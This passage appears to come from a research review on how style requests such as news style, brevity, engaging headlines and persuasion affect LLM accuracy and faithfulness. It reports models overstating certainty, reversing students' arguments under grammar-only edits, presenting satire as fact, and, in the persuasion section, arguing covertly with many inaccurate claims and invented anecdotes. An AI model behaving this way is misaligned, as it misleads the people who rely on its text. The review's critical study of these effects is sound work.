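The measure is not designed to catch new claims. Qwen3's version of the wound finding ends with "offering new hope for advanced healing therapies", which the source sentence does not support. Belem and colleagues chose single sentences partly because models are less likely to add unrelated content at that length. A full news story would leave much more room for such additions.

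### Plain language and medical audiences

The radiology columns of the table come from 800 sentences in chest X-ray reports. Belem and colleagues chose half of the sentences because those expressed uncertainty. Every model except Gemini distorted certainty less often when rewriting the sentences in plain language for patients than when paraphrasing them. The average rate was 20.7% for plain-language rewrites and 29.7% for paraphrases.

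This result does not establish that plain language is a safer style than news, because the prompts differed in more than style. The plain-language prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information, add no findings or interpretations, and omit no medically important details. The paraphrase prompt had none of these instructions, and they may account for the whole difference, especially as similar instructions reduced distortion in the scientific tasks.

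*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) compared summaries written for three audiences under equally strict instructions. The sources were records of 200 completed clinical trials, mostly of cancer treatments. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each record for healthcare providers, for patients, and for payers, who decide which treatments to cover. Every prompt told the model to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of guessing.

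One annotator scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. No audience consistently received more faithful summaries than the others. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse on unsupported claims, which Williams links to the extra paraphrasing and inference that plain language requires. Unsupported claims were the worst problem overall, averaging 1.55, even though every prompt prohibited outside information.

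These results are weak evidence that the audience makes no difference. The 51 summaries were spread over three audiences and three models, so each audience had about 17 summaries and each combination of audience and model had fewer than six. Only a large effect would have stood out. The scores also depend on one person's judgment, and researchers who check rewrites can differ widely in how many problems they see.

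Williams scored all 1,800 summaries with an entailment model, but these scores don't make up for the small human sample. On the 51 summaries that the annotator also scored, the model's scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. Williams points out that an entailment model can miss a plausible addition, such as an explanation of how a drug works that isn't in the trial record.

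The study also had no neutral control, because every prompt named an audience. If writing for any particular audience encourages unsupported claims, all three sets of summaries would contain them, and comparing the sets would not reveal the effect.

### Larger models and repeated rewriting

Most of the five models in the main experiment by Belem and colleagues were small and cheap. The researchers also tried larger models from three of the same companies on the news task. The last column of this table is the difference between the other two.

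| Model | Certainty changed (%) | Raised (%) | Lowered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

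The larger Claude models distorted certainty less often, almost entirely because they overstated less. The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as GPT-5.4-nano, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. So a request for news style doesn't always lead to overstatement, although it usually did in the Claude and Gemini families.

It is harder to say whether larger models are less affected by the style itself. Belem and colleagues did not report paraphrases of the same findings by the larger models, so those models have no neutral control. Claude Opus 4.7 may have distorted fewer news rewrites than Claude Haiku because it responds differently to the style, or because it is more faithful in every kind of rewriting. On radiology paraphrases, which did not call for a livelier style, Opus did hardly any better than Haiku (27.4% against 29.1%).

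A user may also pass a text through a model several times. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds and comparing each result with the original source. For scientific findings, distortion rose mostly in the first round and then leveled off, but for radiology sentences, overstatement kept growing. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed almost flat.

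In one case, the wording about pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "could be" to "may be present" and finally to "are present". Each change could pass as a paraphrase of the previous version, but the last version states as fact what the radiologist had only considered possible. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific findings (4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54), so there were more hedges to drop. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

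### Possible reasons for the increase

News style raises certainty partly by making sentences shorter, since hedges take up words. Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, but news style still had an effect after Belem and colleagues adjusted for length and similarity of meaning. Even among rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of their news versions.

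Random variation in word choice doesn't explain the distortion either. When the researchers made the models always pick the most probable next word, distortion became more common, and most of the additional changes were overstatements.

All the models except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened tentative claims more often than they weakened confident ones. These four models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative quarter of the findings and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most confident quarter. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that models pull every claim toward a middle level of certainty, because the two rates should then be about equal.

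A model might also strengthen the claims its training has led it to support and weaken the others. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they supported or opposed each finding and how strongly. The answers barely correlated with the changes in certainty (about −0.1).

Genre convention is a more promising explanation. News stories commonly open with what researchers "have found" or "discovered", phrasing that makes hedges easy to lose. Models learn from large amounts of such writing, including its exaggerations. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, whose news versions had the highest rates of distortion, often used these phrases. GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the scientists' first-person voice, with phrases such as "We find" and "Our results show".

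That difference complicates the comparison between models. A *New York Times* reporter would not write "we find" about somebody else's study, so GPT-5.4-nano may have distorted less partly because it did less of what the prompt requested. Belem and colleagues measured certainty but not how well each rewrite achieved the news style, so readers cannot tell whether a model wrote good news sentences faithfully or barely changed the source.

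Models also distorted certainty when they paraphrased, and a paraphrase has no news conventions to follow, so genre convention cannot fully explain the distortion. Belem and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may also favor decisive answers, though they did not test this.

Human journalists seem to have distorted certainty less often than the models did. The 397 findings came from a collection that pairs each one with a sentence from a real news story. Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to these pairs, and it flagged a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the five models' news versions.

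This comparison is uncontrolled, as Belem and colleagues acknowledge. The journalists had more than one sentence of context and different aims, and nobody asked them to rewrite that sentence. The selection of pairs also favored the journalists. The researchers kept only pairs that human raters had scored at least 4 out of 5 for reporting the same finding, which would have excluded many news sentences that departed from the paper. Wührl and colleagues found a higher rate in the news reports they studied, even counting only overstatement. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions.

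Even if models learned the habit from journalists, that doesn't make their text more faithful. A news sentence can attribute a tentative finding to its authors and keep the word "may".

### Edits that change an argument

A request to improve or correct a text seems safer than a request for a new genre. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested such requests on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had received comments from an expert and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with one of five instructions:

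- improve the essay in general;
- make only the necessary edits;
- correct the grammar without changing the content;
- finish the essay;
- expand on its ideas.

The last two request new content, so they are not style requests. The most striking results come from the instructions that should have changed the least. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. When Claude corrected the grammar, it changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps" from the second. These changes reversed the student's comparison and made the conclusion more certain. They also left the argument making little sense, because if the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, there would seem to be a reason to go ahead.

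Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed conclusions even under the minimal and grammar-only instructions, but they give examples rather than a count, so the rate is unknown. The expert comments may have contributed to these changes. They covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model told to correct only grammar had also just received suggestions about content. The comments are unlikely to explain everything, because the models changed emotional language even more without them.

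The main measurements are of how far each essay moved from its original draft. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models moved the essays further, and mostly in the same direction, even when instructed to make minimal edits. Under that instruction, they also used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

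These figures show that the models rewrote far more than the instructions called for. But a shift in embedding space doesn't measure how many unsupported claims were added, because an embedding mixes meaning with vocabulary, tone and subject matter. Turning a chatty essay into formal prose could shift its embedding a long way without adding any claims, while changing "tart cherry juice may improve sleep" to "tart cherry juice improves sleep" would barely shift the embedding, even though the second claim is much stronger.

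Belem and colleagues provide some evidence for this, using a different embedding model. When they raised or lowered the certainty of sentences and changed as little else as possible, the altered sentences still scored as almost identical to the originals. Their paraphrases and news versions also scored similarly high for closeness to the source, even though one distorted certainty more than the other. Embedding scores can therefore overstate the harm from a change of style and understate the harm from a small change of wording.

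The students' revisions also differ from a neutral control as a baseline, because the students chose how to use the expert's comments and were free to change their own arguments.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a study in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, about half of them with access to GPT-4o-mini. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who wrote without it. The study doesn't measure faithfulness, since there was no source text. Participants also chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

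### Engaging headlines and stories

Someone who wants a livelier text is more likely to ask a model to "make it engaging" than to imitate a particular newspaper. Yet no published experiment seems to compare the faithfulness of engaging, vivid, story-like or clickbait versions with that of neutral versions by the same model.

Such an experiment could test whether models invent details that a genre calls for but the source lacks. If they do, a request to "make it engaging" should produce more invented people and quotations from a dry abstract than from an interview transcript. The amount of invention should be about the same for both sources if the style itself makes models less accurate.

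Researchers evaluate whether models can produce different styles. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes journalistic, conversational and casual summaries among its fourteen kinds of instruction, and scores each response on whether it follows the instruction. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steers the tone of summaries, with prompts for optimistic and critical versions.

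Research on headlines comes closest to testing engagement, and researchers in this area have long recognized that it conflicts with faithfulness. *Attractive or Faithful?* (2020) describes a headline generator that learns from the popularity of articles, with a training method meant to balance engagement and faithfulness. *The Style-Content Duality of Attractiveness* (2020) presents another generator and acknowledges that some of the headlines it produces may be clickbait.

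In a more recent system, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, started from neutral headlines and used two small classifiers to guide a language model as it rewrote them. One classifier favors words that suit a chosen device, such as a provocative question. The other penalizes words that make the headline look like clickbait. The score for each possible next word is, in simplified form,

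score = log p(word) + λ₁ × engagement − λ₂ × clickbait

where p is the probability that the language model gives the word. The researchers compared neutral headlines with engaging ones, both without the clickbait penalty (λ₂ = 0) and with it (λ₂ = 1).

They conclude that the clickbait penalty makes engaging headlines more restrained and more faithful. However, they give only examples and don't measure faithfulness, and the examples cast doubt on this conclusion. One neutral headline reported, citing a statement, that Lockheed Martin had won a Pentagon contract worth $450 million. The engaging version without the penalty kept the amount but turned the contract into an "investment". The version with the penalty dropped the amount, called the deal "lucrative", and added the question "at What Cost to Taxpayers?" In another example, the version with the penalty changed an "ongoing" government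 rift over encryption policy to a "deepening" one and added "secrets" and events "behind closed doors".

The headlines used to train the classifiers have similar problems. Aperstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write clickbait versions of Reuters headlines. In one prompt, they asked it to withhold essential details but add no new facts. The original headline reported that the White House budget chief "expects" a delay in reaching the debt limit, but in the clickbait version he "reveals" a "shocking delay", which presents the expectation as a fact. An instruction against new facts may not stop a model from strengthening an existing claim.

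Stories are also difficult to check automatically, because a detector can flag a good analogy as an error. In *Hallucination or Creativity*, Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026) built a system that turns scientific papers into stories for different readers, and tried several ways of detecting unsupported content. One story compared a medical imaging system called HERMES with the Greek messenger god of the same name. A detector that looked for matching passages in the paper flagged the name as a hallucination. The detector missed an actual error in the same story, where the model had expanded FM as "flash memory" instead of "foundation models".

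The analogy is not fully faithful under a strict definition. The description of the Greek god is true but added, like the melatonin sentence, though few readers would mistake it for part of the research. But the story also calls the imaging system a "swift messenger", which implies that it is fast. A careful checker would ignore the mythology and check whether the paper supports the implied speed.

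When used as a judge, a small Qwen model missed invented affiliations and flagged names that were in the paper. GPT-5.1 matched human judgment more closely but still treated harmless explanations as errors. Argese and colleagues settled on a much simpler test, which checks whether the people and organizations named in a story also appear in the paper but cannot detect invented results.

They evaluated 76 stories from the system and found that fine-tuning the model made its stories more readable, while its score on the test of names fell slightly, from 0.957 to 0.925. Neither figure shows the effect of asking for a story, because they did not compare the stories with plain summaries of the same papers. Even that comparison could mislead with these detectors, because an overly strict judge would penalize stories for their analogies and the test of names would miss most of the ways a story can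 misreport a study.

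## Experiments on brevity

Two experiments on brevity seem to conflict. Researchers at Giskard, a company that sells tests of AI systems, found that telling models to answer briefly made most of them more likely to present misinformation as fact. A team in Saudi Arabia found that limiting summaries to 50 words reduced the share that LLM judges marked as inaccurate. Both effects are possible, because a short answer to a misleading question may omit the correction, and a short summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. However, the evidence on summaries is weak, since the entire improvement came from one of the five judges. Both experiments tested for fabrication, but neither compared how much important information the short and long versions left out.

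### Brief answers to misleading questions

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, based on satirical articles and ironic forum posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. The plan was a joke, but one model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders. The models had no article to consult, so the test measures factuality, not faithfulness to a source.

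The researchers varied the system prompt, the instructions an app's developer gives a model before the user's question. In a typical neutral prompt, the model's task was to answer the user's questions. The brevity prompts used nearly the same wording but added "briefly", "in a few words" or a similar phrase. Each model gave about 430 answers with neutral prompts and 446 with brevity prompts. Three LLM judges then voted on whether each answer presented the satire as fact.

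Asking for brief answers significantly lowered resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. These included GPT-4o, Mistral Large and all three Claude models tested. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max, showed no clear effect.

The effect does not seem to be just a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In a separate test, Le Jeune and colleagues varied how confidently users stated false claims, and seven models corrected confident users about as often as unsure ones. But requests for brevity made five of those seven, including the three Claude models, significantly worse at handling the satirical questions.

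### Why brevity might protect a false premise

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) gives Giskard's own explanation, which is that a good rebuttal usually takes more words than a wrong answer. A model that must be brief can therefore either give a short wrong answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful.

Lack of room cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the judges did not require a full rebuttal. Their instructions were to accept an answer in which the model said only that it was not aware of the event. A seven-word answer such as "No country has announced such a plan" would have passed.

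An instruction to use few words may also suggest that the question has a short answer, such as the name of a country, which the model then supplies. Another possibility is that a longer answer gives a model more chance to detect that the premise is false. The models in this test were not reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so they could do that work only in the answer itself. Le Jeune and colleagues did not test either explanation.

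Brevity also affects how many false claims a wrong answer contains. The long answer about Italy included a deployment, a secret agreement and the agreement's name. A brief answer might have been just "Italy", which is one false claim instead of several. Phare counts each wrong answer as a single failure, so a request for brevity could increase the share of answers containing a fabrication while reducing the total number of fabricated claims.

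The user may not have asked for brevity. Dora points out that many developers want concise output because it is cheaper and faster, and they can request it in a system prompt that the user never sees.

The models in the 2025 paper are now old, and Giskard's later results do not show whether brevity has the same effect on current ones. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) reported little or no improvement in hallucination resistance from GPT-4o to GPT-5, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that users stated outright, but no better at resisting false premises built into questions. This counts somewhat against the idea that models only need more space to reason, but Berenstein does not report results for brief and neutral prompts separately. Giskard's *Choosing safer LLMs* reports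 that the benchmark covered 71 models by July 2026, including GPT 5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, but gives no scores.

### A 50-word limit on summaries

Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, asked models to summarize 100 Arabic texts from BBC news articles and Saudi privacy policies, with either no length limit or a 50-word limit. Five LLM judges compared each summary with its source and labeled it accurate, inaccurate or not a summary.

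The judges found 7.20% of the unlimited summaries unfaithful, compared with 5.04% of the limited ones, a relative reduction of 30% (p = 0.0013).

Shorter length alone could explain a reduction of this size. If the error rate per claim stayed constant, just under a third fewer claims would produce it.

Alotaibi and colleagues accept that this contributes to the result but argue that it is not the full explanation. One of their reasons is that the models kept the same ranking under the limit. But the ranking would also stay the same if every model made the same kinds of errors and simply wrote less.

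Their other reason is the claim that Jais-70B, a model built for Arabic, became less faithful under the 50-word limit. The experiment cannot show how the limit affected Jais, because Jais wrote no summaries under it. The rate they cite, which rose from 15.67% to 18.2%, is how often Jais, acting as a judge, marked summaries by all the models as unfaithful.

### How much of the improvement survives

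The 7.20% average for unlimited summaries covers six models, while the 5.04% average covers five, because Jais wrote only unlimited summaries. For the five models that wrote both kinds, the unlimited average is 7.28%, which makes the improvement slightly larger.

The results are less encouraging when split by judge. The table shows how many summaries each judge found unfaithful, out of 500 per condition. It includes only the five models that wrote both kinds of summary.

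| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 67 | 11 |
| ALLaM | 16 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5 |
| Jais-70B | 89 | 91 |
| Total | 182 | 126 |

The total and Llama's count each fell by 56. The other four judges together found 115 unfaithful summaries both with and without the limit.

The significance test treats every verdict as independent, as if each judge had read a different summary. In fact, all five judges read the same summaries, and an obvious error is likely to draw several negative verdicts. If the average correlation between two judges' verdicts on the same summary is ρ, then five judges provide as much information as

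5 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, they are worth 2.5 judges, and the result for the five shared models would still be statistically significant. At 0.5, they are worth 1.7, and it would fall just short. The true correlation is probably at the lower end, because judges who flag such different numbers of summaries cannot agree very closely. The summaries are not independent of one another either, since all of them describe the same 100 texts.

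Dependence on one judge is a bigger problem than correlated verdicts. A t-test of whether a typical judge saw an improvement, with the five judges as the sample, gives a p-value of about 0.37. A test with five judges is weak, but the result shows that the data provide little evidence about what a different judge would have found.

The change in Llama's verdict is much too large to be chance, so the summaries must have changed in some way. Llama may have flagged real errors in the longer summaries that most of the other judges missed, or it may have flagged something harmless that is more common in longer summaries. People would have to read the flagged summaries to settle this, but Alotaibi and colleagues did no formal human evaluation. One of them informally checked about 100 outputs from each experiment.

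The short texts also limit what the experiment can show. The researchers had cut them to between 500 and 700 characters, or roughly 100 words, so even a summary with no length limit may not have been much longer than 50 words. Limiting the summary of a ten-page report to 50 words could have a very different effect on both fabrication and omission.

### When brevity removes a correction

Even without this experiment, there is reason to expect a shorter summary of a reliable article to contain fewer fabrications, because it makes fewer claims and the request for it contains no false premise to correct.

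The satirical questions in Phare are different because the most important part of a good answer is something the user did not ask for. The user asks for the name of a country, but needs to be told that the plan in the question does not exist. An instruction to answer briefly discourages this extra information.

A supplied source would not always prevent this. Suppose a reader gives a model the cherry juice passage and asks, "In a few words, how much longer does tart cherry juice make people sleep?" The answer "About 20 minutes" matches the number in the source but still misleads, because it doesn't correct the reader's assumption that the juice caused the difference. A better answer would be "Drinkers reported 20 minutes more, but the study can't show that the juice caused it." Neither Phare nor the 50-word study tested misleading questions about a supplied text, although people often ask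 them.

### Errors near the end of long summaries

If a model becomes less accurate as it writes, a length limit could help by stopping it early. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that errors were concentrated toward the end of summaries. They tested four small models on sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some summaries were 100 to 200 words long, while others could be up to 30% as long as the source.

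To locate the errors, they split each summary into atomic facts and used an entailment model to compare each fact with the source. They then divided the summary into five equal parts and calculated

drop at the end = average score of the first four parts − score of the last part

In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the five parts scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61, which puts the last part about 0.11 below the average of the first four. The last part scored below that average at every source length tested, by 0.03 to 0.12. Mistral 7B was an exception, as the last part of its summaries scored at least as well as the average of the rest at six of the eight source lengths.

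The decline does not seem to be a normal feature of summaries. In human-written summaries of news articles, scores dipped in the middle and recovered by the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that models gradually attend more to their own text and less to the source. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral spread its attention evenly. This fits their explanation, but a comparison of two models cannot establish the cause.

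Part of the decline may also come from the scoring method. Like SummaC, it can give a low score to a correct statement that combines several passages of the source, and models often end long summaries with such a statement. The human-written news summaries may have scored better at the end partly because they had no concluding overview.

Even if long summaries do become less faithful toward the end, a length limit would not fully solve the problem. Summaries of 100 to 200 words by three of the four models showed a similar but smaller decline.

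Longer summaries did not have clearly higher error rates overall. On a separate measure, Llama's long summaries scored 83.3% for faithfulness when the source had 1,000 tokens and 86.8% when it had 8,000, even though summaries of the longer source could be eight times as long. A length limit can therefore reduce the number of errors without making the remaining sentences more reliable.

Summarizing an article in sections and then merging the results may also avoid most of the decline without shortening the summary. When Yang and colleagues had Llama do this with 7,000-token articles, the drop at the end shrank from 0.10 to 0.02. They did not compare how much of the source each method covered.

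### What a short version leaves out

Fewer fabrications help only if the short version keeps what the reader needs. The judges in the 50-word study would presumably have marked the brief cherry juice summary as accurate despite its missing warnings, and a short news alert that left out a caveat would pass most tests of faithfulness.

Alotaibi and colleagues did measure completeness, the share of a text's claims that its summary preserves. They cite a score of 0.798 as evidence that ALLaM, another model built for Arabic, can keep the essential information within the limit. But 0.798 is the average score that ALLaM, acting as a judge, gave to summaries by all the models. ALLaM's own summaries averaged 0.465 across the judges.

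These scores also appear to come from the summaries written without the limit, since they include scores for Jais, which wrote none under it. They therefore cannot show what the limit removed. The scores again depend heavily on the judge. On average, GPT-4o found 14% of the claims in the summaries, while ALLaM found 80%. Some of that gap arises because each judge made its own list of claims, and GPT-4o's lists were longer.

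Research on chatbots gives an indirect sense of what is lost when a model is asked to be brief. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reply to everyday and task-related messages in one of twelve styles, such as concise, friendly or engaging. For the neutral control, they removed the style instruction and kept the rest of the prompt. A small Qwen model then compared each styled reply with a neutral one and chose the reply that showed more of a given quality.

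The judge chose the concise reply as more expert 25.6% of the time and as more helpful 23.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It also rated concise replies as slightly less impartial (44.9%). Cho and colleagues think this may be because very short replies omit other points of view. Asking for engaging replies produced the longer reply in 74.6% of comparisons, which left more room for unsupported claims.

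The judge rated style, not accuracy, so a reply could sound expert and still be wrong. The judge may simply have associated length with expertise. The replies had no source text, so the experiment cannot show whether the concise versions omitted anything important. Two of the three models were small, and the third, GPT-5-mini, showed only weak effects on task-related messages.

Asking for both concision and expertise did not produce both. When Cho and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be concise and expert, the judge chose its reply as more expert than the neutral one in 71% of comparisons, up from 28% with the instruction to be concise alone. But the judge chose it as more concise in only 48% of comparisons, down from 81%, so the replies were no longer noticeably more concise than the neutral ones.

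## Experiments on requests to persuade

In three large experiments on political persuasion, prompting a model to argue from facts and evidence changed people's opinions more than any other prompt, but it also lowered the share of the model's claims that were accurate. The experiments can't show whether a request to persuade itself lowers accuracy, because they tested only models that were told to persuade. The models also had no source text, so the experiments measured factuality rather than faithfulness.

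### Three experiments on political opinions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which UK adults discussed a political issue with a language model. The experiments included 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The researchers used 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and 707 political positions. One position was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

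Participants rated their support for a position from 0 to 100, talked with the model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their support again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers told each model which position to argue for and instructed it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They then gave it one of eight prompts, chosen at random:

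- present facts and evidence (the information prompt);
- listen to the person's views before arguing;
- tell stories;
- show that other people agree;
- appeal to the person's moral values;
- debate, using a range of rhetorical devices;
- use any mixture of these strategies;
- "be as persuasive as you can", with no particular strategy.

A request can require the model to invent facts. The storytelling prompt, for example, included an instruction to begin with a story about someone the model had recently spoken to online. The model had no such person to describe, so it had to make one up, as it did with Margaret in the engaging version of the cherry juice study. A fact-checker can look up little in a story about an anonymous stranger, so the accuracy scores in these experiments probably miss most such inventions.

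### How the claims were scored

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

To validate the method, two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 messages. Their average accuracy ratings correlated with the automatic ratings at 0.84, and their average claim counts correlated with the automatic counts at 0.87.

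The agreement is good, but all 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a typical sample. A checker could also be consistently too strict or too lenient and still have a high correlation.

The score is also a poor measure of some of the ways a persuasive text can mislead. A claim that overstates its evidence may still score above 50, and a conversation can contain only accurate claims while leaving out every argument for the other side.

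### The most persuasive prompt lowered accuracy

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for "be as persuasive as you can". The mixture of strategies came second. Listening first and appealing to moral values both did worse than giving the model no strategy.

The table compares the information prompt with the other seven prompts combined. In each cell, the first number is for the other prompts and the second is for the information prompt. The last column estimates the number of inaccurate claims per conversation by multiplying the number of claims by the share that were inaccurate.

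| Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims (%) | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.2 → 9.9 | 2.8 → 11.6 | 82 → 73 | 0.5 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.0 → 14.7 | 8.0 → 21.2 | 70 → 56 | 2.3 → 9.4 |
| *Third experiment* | | | | |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 | 0.3 → 1.7 |
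| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 | 1.5 → 6.2 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 | 2.0 → 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 | 3.5 → 19.4 |

Accuracy fell in all six comparisons. With the information prompt, more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate.

In the third experiment, the models that added the most claims also lost the most accuracy. The August version of GPT-4o added about 8 claims and lost 5 percentage points, while Grok-3 added 22 and lost 28. The other two models fell in between, in the same order on both measures. This may be because a model first uses the facts it recalls reliably, then fills the remaining space with facts it recalls less reliably or claims it makes up. Four models are too few to establish this, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test it directly.

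The extra claims seem to have been less accurate than the rest. In the March version of GPT-4o, the information prompt added about 18 claims per conversation, about 8.5 of them inaccurate. That is nearly half, compared with 22% of claims under the other prompts.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between prompts. GPT-4.5 with the information prompt scored 56% in the second experiment and 72% in the third, although both used the same set of positions. That gap is larger than the effect of the prompt in either experiment. Something other than the model and the prompt must have affected the scores, so comparing prompts within an experiment is safer than quoting any one rate as GPT-4.5's accuracy.

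The accuracy figures also exclude conversations without checkable claims. In the third experiment, these made up about a quarter of the conversations with the other prompts, but almost none of those with the information prompt. A conversation without checkable claims contains no checkable errors, so the percentages understate how much more false information people received with the information prompt.

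### False claims under maximal persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a language model could be if someone used every available method. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, prompt, training and personalization would persuade best, then examined the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4.

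The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. The overall averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation was therefore about

22.5 × 0.300 = 6.8 under maximal persuasion

5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9 on average

The error rate not quite doubled, but the number of errors rose more than sevenfold. Even at the average error rate of 16%, 22.5 claims would have included 3.6 errors, so the number of claims accounts for a little under half of the increase. (The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly lower figures, 22.1 claims and 29.7%, which make 6.6 errors.)

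People in the most persuasive conversations also received a larger number of accurate claims, about 16 compared with fewer than 5. Whether they ended up better informed depends on which claims they believed and remembered.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a request, because the models and training behind the 500 conversations also differed from those behind the average. The table above is better evidence of the prompt's effect.

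### Training models to persuade

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used two methods to train a small and a large open Llama model to persuade. The methods had opposite effects on accuracy.

In the first method, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained a model to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In the second, reward modeling, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. For each response, the Llama model wrote 12 candidates, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive.

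| Training | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in claims per conversation | Change in accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) | +0.42 | +4.89 |

Reward modeling made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but somewhat less accurate. The reward model was trained only to predict what changes opinions, so the selection did not favor true claims over false ones. The same problem could arise when developers train models for sales, votes or engagement.

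Fine-tuning may have improved the Llama models' accuracy by training them to imitate GPT-4o. The examples came from the first experiment, where about two-thirds of the persuasive conversations were with GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the result shows that training on persuasive text does not necessarily make a model less accurate.

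Reward modeling had little effect on the commercial models. In the third experiment, it raised their persuasive effect by 0.80 points and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write such similar candidates that choosing among them makes little difference.

A much larger change came from OpenAI's own training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders can't tell which changes in training were responsible, or whether the same change caused both effects.

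A more persuasive model isn't always less accurate. Among open models with the same basic chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved opinions by about 1 point and was accurate 40% of the time. The largest, with 405 billion, moved them by almost 9 points and was accurate 74% of the time.

### Did the false claims do the persuading?

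Hackenburg and colleagues favor the explanation that models persuade by making many claims, and that the errors are a by-product. Models could also become less accurate because false claims persuade better than true ones. The researchers' evidence supports the first explanation, though not conclusively.

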